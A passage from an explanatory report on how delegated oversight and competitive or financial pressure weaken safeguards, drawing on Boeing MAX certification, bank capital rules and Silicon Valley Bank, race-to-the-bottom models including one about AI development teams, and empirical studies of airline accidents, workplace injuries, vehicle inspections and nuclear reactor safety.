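Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly. After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited production, which countered the pressure to build faster. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing could build no more than 38 MAXs a month from 2024. The FAA approved increases to 42 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026, after reviewing the production lines each time.

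A production limit gives a company a much stronger reason to improve than a typical fine does. The FAA sought $3.1 million for alleged violations that included the door-plug accident, according to Fortune (2025). Before the crashes, the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing's profit on each MAX at $12–15 million, so the proposed fine equaled about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft. At that estimate, building five fewer aircraft each month would cost Boeing $60–75 million a month.

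By late 2026 the limit was no longer the only thing holding production back. Boeing was taking longer than planned to settle at 47 a month because wing production had lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In November a fourth MAX production line cleared a regulatory hurdle, but Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could begin deliveries from that line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

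The FAA has also returned some of the checking to Boeing. An airworthiness certificate, which is separate from design approval, confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternate weeks for some MAXs and 787s. Since 20 July 2026, the FAA has allowed Boeing to issue them for all new aircraft of both types (FAA, 2026). Boeing's wider authority to certify on the FAA's behalf runs for three years from May 2025.

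The FAA has some new evidence to support this relaxation. Over eight months, it found similar production quality whether its own staff or Boeing's issued the certificates. This comparison is a better test than a clean accident record, but it could easily miss rare faults. At 42 aircraft a month, Boeing's staff would have certified at most about 170 MAXs in that time. If they missed a serious defect that FAA inspectors would have caught in one of every 500 aircraft, there was still a 71% chance that the comparison would include no such case. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production, where the door-plug mistake happened.

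### The case for delegation

The long improvement in airline safety is weak evidence in favor of delegation. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers were doing most of the certification work. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, cited this record two months after the Ethiopian crash. But the record excludes both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. Most flights also used older designs, so the record is a poor measure of how well the FAA was checking new ones.

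The practical argument for delegation is stronger. If each of Boeing's 1,500 representatives spent only a fifth of their time on FAA work, replacing them would take 300 full-time specialists, compared with the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office. Many would probably have to come from Boeing, and their knowledge of its newest designs would soon be out of date. Aviation regulators around the world delegate for similar reasons.

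The MAX case also supports the claim that the builder knows the product best. Boeing's representatives asked about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and about faulty readings more than two years before the first crash. But they worked for Boeing, which had a stake in the answer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". In several cases, no rule required them to tell the FAA what they knew. Delegation could have worked better if they had been required to report such concerns directly to the FAA and the FAA had kept the final decision on MCAS.

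## Finance: thinner capital and looser lending standards

Bank regulators delegate too. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they increasingly let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is a bank's safety margin, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first.

Two hypothetical banks each own loans and bonds worth 100 and make a profit of 1 a year. The careful bank has capital of 10 and has borrowed the other 90, so its owners earn 10% a year. The thinly capitalized bank has capital of 3 and has borrowed 97, so its owners earn 33%, ignoring the extra interest it would pay. If the assets of both banks then fall in value by 4%, to 96, the careful bank still has capital of 6, but the thinly capitalized bank fails because it owes 97, more than its assets are worth.

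Owners can profit from thin capital even if they expect the crash. Suppose it comes in the last of 20 years. The thin bank's owners collect 19 in profit and then lose their 3, a net gain of 16 on an investment of 3. The careful bank's owners collect the same profit and lose 4, a net gain of 15 on an investment of 10. The thin bank's owners do better because they can lose only the 3 they invested. Depositors, other lenders or taxpayers bear the remaining loss of 1.

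In good years, competition makes it harder for the careful bank to keep its extra capital. If the thin bank's owners accept a 15% annual return, the bank needs a profit of only 0.45 and can use the other 0.55 to offer cheaper loans. If the careful bank matches those prices, its owners earn 4.5%. They will probably ask its managers why the bank needs so much capital when nothing has gone wrong for years.

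### Capital set by the banks' own models

Regulators set minimum capital requirements to limit this pressure. Under the first Basel agreement, an international standard from 1988, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage at 50%, and most rich countries' government bonds at zero. A bank with $100 of mortgages therefore needed $4 of capital.

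The second Basel agreement, in 2004, let large banks estimate the risks themselves. If a bank's model gave its mortgages a risk weight of 15%, the bank needed capital equal to only 1.2% of the amount lent. There was a good argument for this, because a fixed weight treats a mortgage for half the value of a house the same as one for nearly all of it. But a bank gains from a low estimate, and its records may not go back far enough to include a housing crash.

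The second Basel agreement was only partly to blame for the 2008 financial crisis. European banks could not use its most advanced methods until that year, and American commercial banks started later still. But regulators had let banks use their own models to calculate the capital required for their trading since the late 1990s, and America's largest investment banks got a similar option in 2004.

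### The dispute over the SEC's 2004 rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the brokerage arms of investment banks such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. Each brokerage had to keep its net capital above a minimum. It calculated net capital by taking its capital and subtracting an amount for each holding that might lose value. In 2004 the SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* let the largest firms use mathematical models to calculate these deductions.

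The SEC expected the deductions to shrink by about 40%. A firm with capital of 10 and deductions of 5 would then have deductions of 3, and its net capital would rise from 5 to 7 without any new money.

After the crisis, economists including Joseph Stiglitz and Alan Blinder blamed this rule for a surge in the investment banks' leverage, the ratio of their assets to their capital. In a popular version of the story, the SEC had abolished a leverage limit of 12 to 1. American Banker's *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books* argues more narrowly that the models themselves were the problem. It points out that Lehman and Bear Stearns failed and that several other firms using the new method needed government help.

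Defenders of the SEC say it never loosened the leverage limit. RealClearMarkets' *The Foul Deed of the SEC in 2004* (2011) cites a study by Congress's auditors and a speech by SEC official Erik Sirri as evidence that capital requirements did not materially change. Naked Capitalism's *Debunking the Myth* (2012) adds that the investment banks' leverage was as high in 1997 and 1998 as just before the crisis.

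The Baseline Scenario's *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (2012) takes a middle position that fits the evidence best. The 2004 rule kept the same leverage limit but changed how firms calculated net capital. By the SEC's own estimate, the rule weakened a safeguard, although the SEC also placed the firms under closer supervision in exchange. The rule is unlikely to be the main reason for the firms' high leverage, which had reached the same level under the old rule.

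### Looser lending standards

Another safeguard is the lender's check on whether a borrower can repay. A bank that keeps a mortgage has good reason to check, because it loses money if the borrower defaults. Securitisation weakens that reason because the lender sells the mortgage. A financial firm then pools it with thousands of others, and investors buy bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' payments.

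Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, measured the effect by comparing defaults on either side of a credit score of 620. Mortgage investors treated that score as a rough cut-off, so loans just above it were easier to sell. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 carry almost the same risk, so a jump in defaults just above 620 would suggest that lenders had checked those borrowers less carefully.

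The researchers studied more than a million American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, from 2001 to 2006. Among loans with little proof of income, lenders securitised more than twice as many just above the cut-off as just below it. The loans just above it should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted about 20% more often. The version published in 2010 puts the difference at 10% to 25%, so if 10% of the loans just below the cut-off defaulted, 11% to 12.5% of those just above it would have.

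Another possible explanation is that lenders chose 620 themselves, as the score below which a thorough check was worth its cost, and might have done so without any securitisation. The jump in defaults would then show that checks work, but not why lenders made fewer of them. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) re-examined the question with data that included loans banks had kept. It again found that securitisation affected screening, but specifically for subprime loans with little documentation.

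Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) found in *Financial regulation and securitization* that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. They suggest that lightly regulated lenders may have been more careful because their funding was fragile.

Securitisation was also only one reason lending standards fell. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2008) compared local housing markets across the United States. Standards fell further in places with bigger credit booms, faster-rising house prices and more securitisation. They also fell when large new lenders entered a market. A later version of the study reports that where demand for credit grew faster, lenders rejected a smaller share of applicants and paid less attention to the size of the loan relative to the applicant's income. These results held after controlling for house prices and securitisation.

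The finding about new lenders is direct evidence that competition weakened a safeguard, but it is not conclusive, because lenders choose which markets to enter and may prefer those where standards are already falling. The boom also made looser lending look safe. While house prices rise, a borrower who cannot pay can sell the house and repay the loan, so few loans go bad. Lenders who took the low losses as proof that they could relax their checks made the same mistake NASA's managers made after 24 safe flights.

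### Competition between rating agencies

Investors in mortgage bonds could rarely inspect thousands of loans, so they relied on credit ratings, which are grades of how likely a bond is to be repaid. Rating agencies get most of their fees from bond sellers. An agency with a reputation for honesty can charge more, but a seller can take its business to a rival that gives higher ratings.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested which effect was stronger for American companies' debt. Moody's and S&P had dominated the ratings business until Fitch grew from roughly a tenth of the market to about a third in the decade before the crisis. The paper compared industries and found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. Their ratings in those industries also agreed less with the interest rates investors demanded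 and predicted defaults less well, which suggests that the higher ratings didn't simply reflect safer companies.

But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were unusual in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for such differences and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

The evidence from government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. None of these studies covers the mortgage bonds at the centre of the 2008 crisis, so they cannot show how much competition inflated those bonds' ratings.

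### Simple rules and complex ones

Models and ratings made capital rules much more complicated. The first Basel agreement was about 30 pages long, and the third, drawn up after the crisis, had more than 600. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) mocked the result as the "Tower of Basel". They argued that regulators could learn from a dog, which catches a frisbee without solving equations by following a simple rule about where to look while it runs.

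They thought complex rules were easier to game, since every extra category gives a bank another way to reduce its capital requirement without reducing its risk. Suppose a rule requires capital of 8 for company loans of 100, but only 1.6 for top-rated mortgage bonds of 100. A bank with capital of 8 can then hold either 100 of the loans or 500 of the bonds and meet the rule exactly. If the assets fall in value by 4%, a bank holding the loans loses 4 and survives, while a bank holding the bonds loses 20 and fails.

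Haldane and Madouros also compared how well simple and complex measures predicted bank failure. Among about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006, a simple ratio of capital to total assets distinguished the banks that failed in the crisis from those that survived. The official ratio, based on risk-weighted assets, did not do so reliably. One likely reason is that a complex measure needs a lot of data to set its many weights accurately, and banking crises are too rare to provide enough.

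This evidence comes from a single crisis, in which many banks failed because of the same mortgage bonds. The official rules happened to treat those bonds as very safe, so the comparison was made when the risk weights were least accurate. Simple rules can also encourage risk-taking. If a bank needs the same capital for a government bond as for a speculative loan, it has a reason to choose the loan, which pays more.

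### Tightening, loosening and Silicon Valley Bank

After the crisis, regulators rebuilt much of the margin. The third Basel agreement raised the requirement for the best kind of capital, mainly shareholders' money, from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, and set it higher for the biggest banks. The US Federal Reserve also began regular stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession.

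In 2018, ten years after the crisis, the US Congress loosened some of these rules by raising the size at which a bank automatically faced stricter requirements from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its own requirements for many banks between those sizes.

One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies. Its assets roughly tripled in two years, to more than $200 billion at the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were very low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds pay 4%.

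By the end of 2022, bonds that Silicon Valley Bank planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of its capital, so its official capital ratio was about 12%, well above the required 7%. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

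The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure, including its own role, and blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew larger and more complex, and had done too little about those they found. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors when it failed. When its own model of interest-rate risk produced a worrying result, the bank changed the model's assumptions, much as NASA had changed its definition of failure when turbine blades cracked.

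The review's most disputed conclusion is that the looser rules, and a shift toward less assertive supervision, contributed to the failure. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, calls the findings about supervision the most interesting in the review, but also the most nebulous. The effect of the rules is easier to estimate. By the Federal Reserve's calculations, the old rules would have made the bank count about $1.9 billion of bond losses against its capital. They would also have required it to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and in February 2023 it would have been about 17% short of that requirement. The old rules might have forced the bank to act sooner, but they would still not have counted the $15 billion.

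American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* points to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises rather than the 2018 changes. Those triggered the losses, but they affected every American bank and most survived, so they cannot explain why this bank had so little protection.

According to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), a later independent review by the Starling Advisory Group made the preliminary findings that one official in Washington was responsible for supervision while regional Reserve Banks carried it out, and that a growing number of committees delayed decisions. Each review supports the policy of the official who relies on it. Michael Barr, who led the first review, wanted stricter rules, while Michelle Bowman, who now holds his post and cites the second, is loosening them.

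### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In 2023, after the failure, American regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks by 16%, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve proposed a milder version with a 9% increase for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Neither took effect, and in March 2026 regulators proposed a cut instead. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for the proposals, with Barr against.

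Britain is also loosening its rules. This is the position in both countries in early December 2026:

| Change | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US leverage rule for the largest banks | Under 2% less capital for parent companies, and a larger cut for some subsidiaries | Final in November 2025 |
| US stress tests | The Federal Reserve averages results over two years and invites comments on its models and scenarios | Final in September 2026 |
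| US risk-based capital rules | 4.8% less capital for the largest banks, 5.2% less for other large banks and 7.8% less for smaller ones | Proposed; Bowman expects to finish by the end of the year |
| UK capital benchmark | Down from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets | Announced in late 2025 |
| UK requirements for individual banks | Down by 0.5 percentage points in total | Announced; consultation due in early 2027 |

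These cuts are small compared with the increases after 2008. If a large American bank had to hold capital of 10, a 4.8% cut would reduce that to about 9.5. The bank could still survive a loss three times as large as one that would destroy the thin bank with capital of 3.

The American package also tightens some rules. According to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief*, banks with at least $100 billion in assets would have to count most unrealised losses on bonds they might sell, with the change phased in over five years. This would restore a protection that Silicon Valley Bank had escaped, though losses on bonds that banks plan to keep would still not count.

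The largest banks would also stop using their own models to calculate risk weights, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. This change may fit Haldane and Madouros's argument for simpler regulation, though the length of the proposals, more than 1,500 pages, may not.

### When loosening corrects an excess

Lowering capital requirements does not always erode safety, because some post-crisis rules made safe activities needlessly expensive. Suppose a bank must hold capital of 5 against government bonds of 100, and its owners want to earn 10% a year on that capital. The bonds must then earn a profit of 0.5 a year. If trading them earns only 0.2, the bank will do less of it, and in a crisis there may be too few buyers for government debt. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026)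 reports that regulators eased the leverage rule for this reason.

Rules can also become stricter, rather than weaker, without anyone deciding that they should. Bowman has pointed out that regulators have not updated some dollar thresholds in four decades. At 3% annual inflation, prices more than triple in that time, so a threshold meant for big banks gradually applies to much smaller ones.

Recent stress tests give the Bank of England some new evidence for part of its cut to capital requirements. It had required extra capital from banks that lend mostly within Britain because their loans are less diversified. But the tests did not indicate that these banks were more exposed to economic downturns, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*. Banks had also complained that overlapping rules counted the same risk more than once. If they are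 right, removing the overlap takes away little protection.

Other reasons for loosening have less to do with the hazard. American regulators presented their proposals partly as a way to increase lending. It is reasonable to weigh the real benefits of more lending against the risk, but wanting them is not evidence that banks have become safer. Newmoney's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* reports that British banks have pressed for lower requirements partly because deregulation is helping their American rivals. Britain's finance minister called for bolder changes a few weeks before the November announcement.

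The Bank of England resisted some of this pressure by keeping a separate 2% buffer for use in a downturn and warning that deeper cuts would make the banking system less able to absorb shocks. Yet it made its own cuts while its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned of a growing risk that several weaknesses in the financial system would cause trouble at once. Banks find it hardest to rebuild capital after such shocks, because they then have losses and investors are reluctant to put in money.

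The advocacy group Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and Bowman over the US proposals, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to shape the rules. If true, this would suggest regulatory capture. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

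### A hazard that reacts to the safeguard

Bankers and borrowers change their behavior in response to lending limits, whereas a steel rope does not respond to the limit an engineer sets for its wear. Once mortgage investors relied on a credit score of 620, lenders knew which loans they could sell most easily. Loans just above that score turned out worse than those just below it, so the score had become less useful as a warning where investors relied on it most.

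Stress tests have the same problem. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve will seek comments on its models and scenarios every year. Outside experts may find mistakes, which would improve the tests. But a bank that knows how the test works can buy assets that do well in it, even if they would do badly in a slightly different crisis.

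Strict rules can also push risky activity to places where the rules do not apply. The American proposals aim partly to reduce the incentive for lending to move outside regulated banks, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution*. Risk that moves outside the banks can still return to them, because they lend to hedge funds and other investors. The Bank of England warns that if heavily indebted investors had to sell assets quickly in a crisis, the losses could spread to the banks that finance them.

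This also complicates the case for simple rules. The plain ratio of capital to total assets predicted failures well in 2006, but few countries outside North America then enforced a minimum, so most banks had little reason to manipulate the ratio. It may predict less well once every large bank has to meet a minimum.

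## Competition and safety: what models predict and measurements show

A bank that holds little capital can undercut a more careful bank, which then has a reason to reduce its own capital. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because its rivals do, or may. Production pressure is a broader term for any pressure on people in an organisation to deliver sooner, at lower cost or in greater volume, and it can arise without a rival. NASA had no rival racing it to fly a space shuttle in 1986, but its managers still had a launch schedule to keep.

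Competition is the problem if a company would keep a safeguard once all its rivals had to keep theirs. In that case, a rule that binds everyone removes the reason to cut it. If the company is instead short of money, the rule doesn't relieve the shortage, and someone will have to check that the company complies. The Boeing 737 MAX falls somewhere between these cases. Boeing hurried because of Airbus's new aircraft, but it was not copying a lower safety standard at Airbus.

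### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to the bottom. The model describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but it applies to any technology race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

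Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 no matter who causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and there is no risk of disaster. If one team lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team benefits from reducing safety.

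The other team has the same reason to cut safety, so both keep cutting until it no longer helps. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from cutting another 0.01 are both about 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races end in disaster, so each team's chance of a successful project has dropped from 50% to 25%.

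With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), or 1 if that figure is higher than 1. The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They produce these risks of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
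| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project more dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the risk because teams mind losing less. A higher µ, which makes differences in skill matter more, also reduces it because a team gains less by dropping precautions.

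The risk also depends on what teams know about capability. A team that knows it is weak can win only if its rivals are weak too, so it has little to lose by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. With an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

In this model, teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own, but knowing more does not always increase the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, teams are safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. With the same enmity and a µ of 6, if each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks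 with safety.

The model leaves out customers, regulators and insurers, and the teams choose their precautions only once. Finishing sooner has no value in the model except to beat a rival, so full precautions are always best for the teams as a group.

### When speed is worth something

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) changed that last assumption in *To regulate or not* and so reached a different conclusion about regulation. In their model, developers must complete a number of steps to win a large prize. Those who skip precautions work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers also tend to copy others who are doing well.

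Suppose developers who cut corners work 1.5 times as fast. If two careful developers share the prize, call what each earns per unit of time 1. In a short race, where the prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, the payoffs are roughly these:

| Chance of a setback | Each, if both are careful | Each, if both cut corners | One who cuts corners against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
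| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

The careful rival in the last column earns almost nothing. At a 60% risk, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners, so corner-cutting spreads. A rule enforcing precautions would help them. At 90%, cutting corners does so badly that careful developers come to dominate without a rule. At 20%, both do better by taking the risk, and the rule would only slow them down.

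At this speed, a rule helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. In general, it helps when the risk is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s now stands for the speed of a developer who cuts corners.

The length of the race also matters, because developers care more about what they earn at each step when the prize is far off. At a 60% risk, developers mostly cut corners in short races and mostly behave carefully in long ones. Han and colleagues also find some long races in which developers would do better if they were less cautious.

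However, welfare in this analysis means the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to bystanders. The results hold when a setback also hurts other developers in the race, but a disaster that killed bystanders could make corner-cutting harmful at a much lower level of risk. For example, a 20% chance of losing one's own investment may be acceptable, but few people would accept a 20% chance of another disaster like Bhopal.

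Neither paper tested its model on real races. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested a related model on structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other molecules and compete to publish first. A public database gives each structure objective quality scores. The most promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first, which suggests that the race caused it. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. The study measured scientific quality rather than safety, but it is good evidence that people rush more when they fear a rival will get there first.

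### Airline profits and accidents

Studies of safety itself more often measure financial pressure than competition. They improve on accident investigations by including companies where nothing went wrong.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating profit margin in one year with its accidents in the next, allowing for the number and length of its flights, its experience, its foreign routes and the harsh conditions in Alaska. When the margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, the next year's accident rate was about 7.4% lower. For an airline with the average rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

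Accidents are rare, so this estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 15% drop to a rise of less than 1%. But when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated link was stronger and more precise. So good managers who keep an airline both profitable and safe cannot fully explain the link.

The link was strongest among small airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among large ones. Reports of less serious incidents showed the same contrast, although a careful airline may report more of its incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

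America stopped regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to more competition. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer run of data and found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. The accident rate could rise even as flying became less deadly, because official counts include accidents in which nobody dies. Neither trend shows what would have happened if fares had stayed regulated.

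Unlike Rose, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. His analysis, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, covered 133 American airlines and 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. Every 10% an airline was above or below its target was associated with a 7% lower risk, so an airline 30% away from its target would have about 20% fewer accidents than one exactly on it.

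The two studies give conflicting predictions for an airline that is losing a lot of money. Rose's results suggest it will have more accidents, at least if it is small, while Madsen's suggest it will have fewer if its target is out of reach. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 lesser incidents. He thinks people take risks to hit a goal without realising it, but he could not observe those risks directly. Airlines far from their targets may also differ in other ways, for example by cutting their most difficult routes.

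### Injuries at firms under financial pressure

Workplace injuries are much more common than plane crashes, so they give researchers more data. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises their study of firms under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Investors can punish a firm for missing a forecast by even a tiny amount. When eBay's profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below the forecast, its share price fell 22%.

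Caskey and Ozel used data on 868 firms from 2002 to 2011. They singled out firms that had met the earnings forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents a share, since managers there had probably strained to meet it. Injury rates were about 12% higher at these firms than at the others. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, about one worker in 24 had a recorded injury in a typical workplace at these firms, compared with one in 27 elsewhere.

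Injuries were also higher where these firms had cut optional spending or got more output from each worker, which fits the idea that they trained people less and worked them harder. But firms do not publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers had to infer the cuts from broader figures. The comparison is also imperfect, because a firm that tried just as hard to meet its earnings target but missed by a cent counts among the firms under less pressure.

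Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched American injury records for 2002–2009 to company accounts to test whether a shortage of money leads to injuries. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's debt relative to its assets was associated with a 5.6% higher injury rate the following year. Injuries did not rise before the debt did, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

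Indebted firms may simply do more dangerous work, because heavy machinery is good security for a loan. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad
- the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008
- the large swings in oil prices during the 2000s

Injuries generally fell at firms that gained money and rose at firms that lost it. The estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8% to 12%. Firms were not randomly assigned to these events, so some other difference between them could explain any one result, but it is harder to explain all three that way.

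In a 2003 study, Filer and Golbe found, to the contrary, that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small and that the study counted violations rather than injuries. A firm can save on training or maintenance without committing a violation that an inspector would notice.

Newer studies also report mixed results. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse after firms broke the terms of their loans and lenders pressed them to cut costs. Another 2023 study found injury rates 10% higher at firms targeted by short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall. But research published in 2020 found that safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms bought public companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Such buyouts usually add debt, so Cohn and Wardlaw's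 results might suggest that safety would get worse. It may have improved because managers no longer had to meet a quarterly forecast, or because the new owners wanted a clean record to show future buyers.

### Competition among vehicle inspectors

These studies show that money troubles can weaken safety inside a firm, but a monopoly can have money troubles too. To measure a race to the bottom, researchers need to compare similar firms with different numbers of rivals.

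*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, but facilities could still compete by passing cars that should have failed. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer can bring in thousands of dollars of repair work.

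On average, about 700 of every 10,000 cars failed. One more competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility reduced that number by about seven, or 1%. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers controlled for each car's age, mileage, model and area. New facilities were especially lenient when they faced competition.

The main weakness is that the researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without seeing inspectors cheat, and busy areas might have cleaner cars. Two comparisons make that explanation less likely. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had a larger effect on cars built before 2001, whose results were easiest to manipulate. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets several self-checks, and the rules let these older cars pass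 with two checks incomplete, compared with one for newer cars.

The same thing happened in Sweden, where the authorities had designed the market to discourage cheating. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 and found that inspectors passed more cars where they faced more competition. These tests are more closely related to accident prevention than emissions tests are, because inspectors check whether a car is safe to drive.

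Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study whose models linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions tests. The study used on-road exhaust measurements, which software designed to recognise a laboratory test cannot falsify.

These findings are consistent with the evidence, though mixed, that competition among credit rating agencies raised ratings. In each case, the customer chooses who does the checking and wants a favorable result.

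### When competition made reactors safer

Nuclear power provides the best evidence on the other side. Starting in the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and price-regulated utilities transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected them to manage the reactors better.

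Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared how safety changed at the reactors that changed hands and at those that did not. Before the transfers, the two groups had similar safety records and were on similar trends. Hausman's doctoral thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), gives these estimates of the effect:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
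| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
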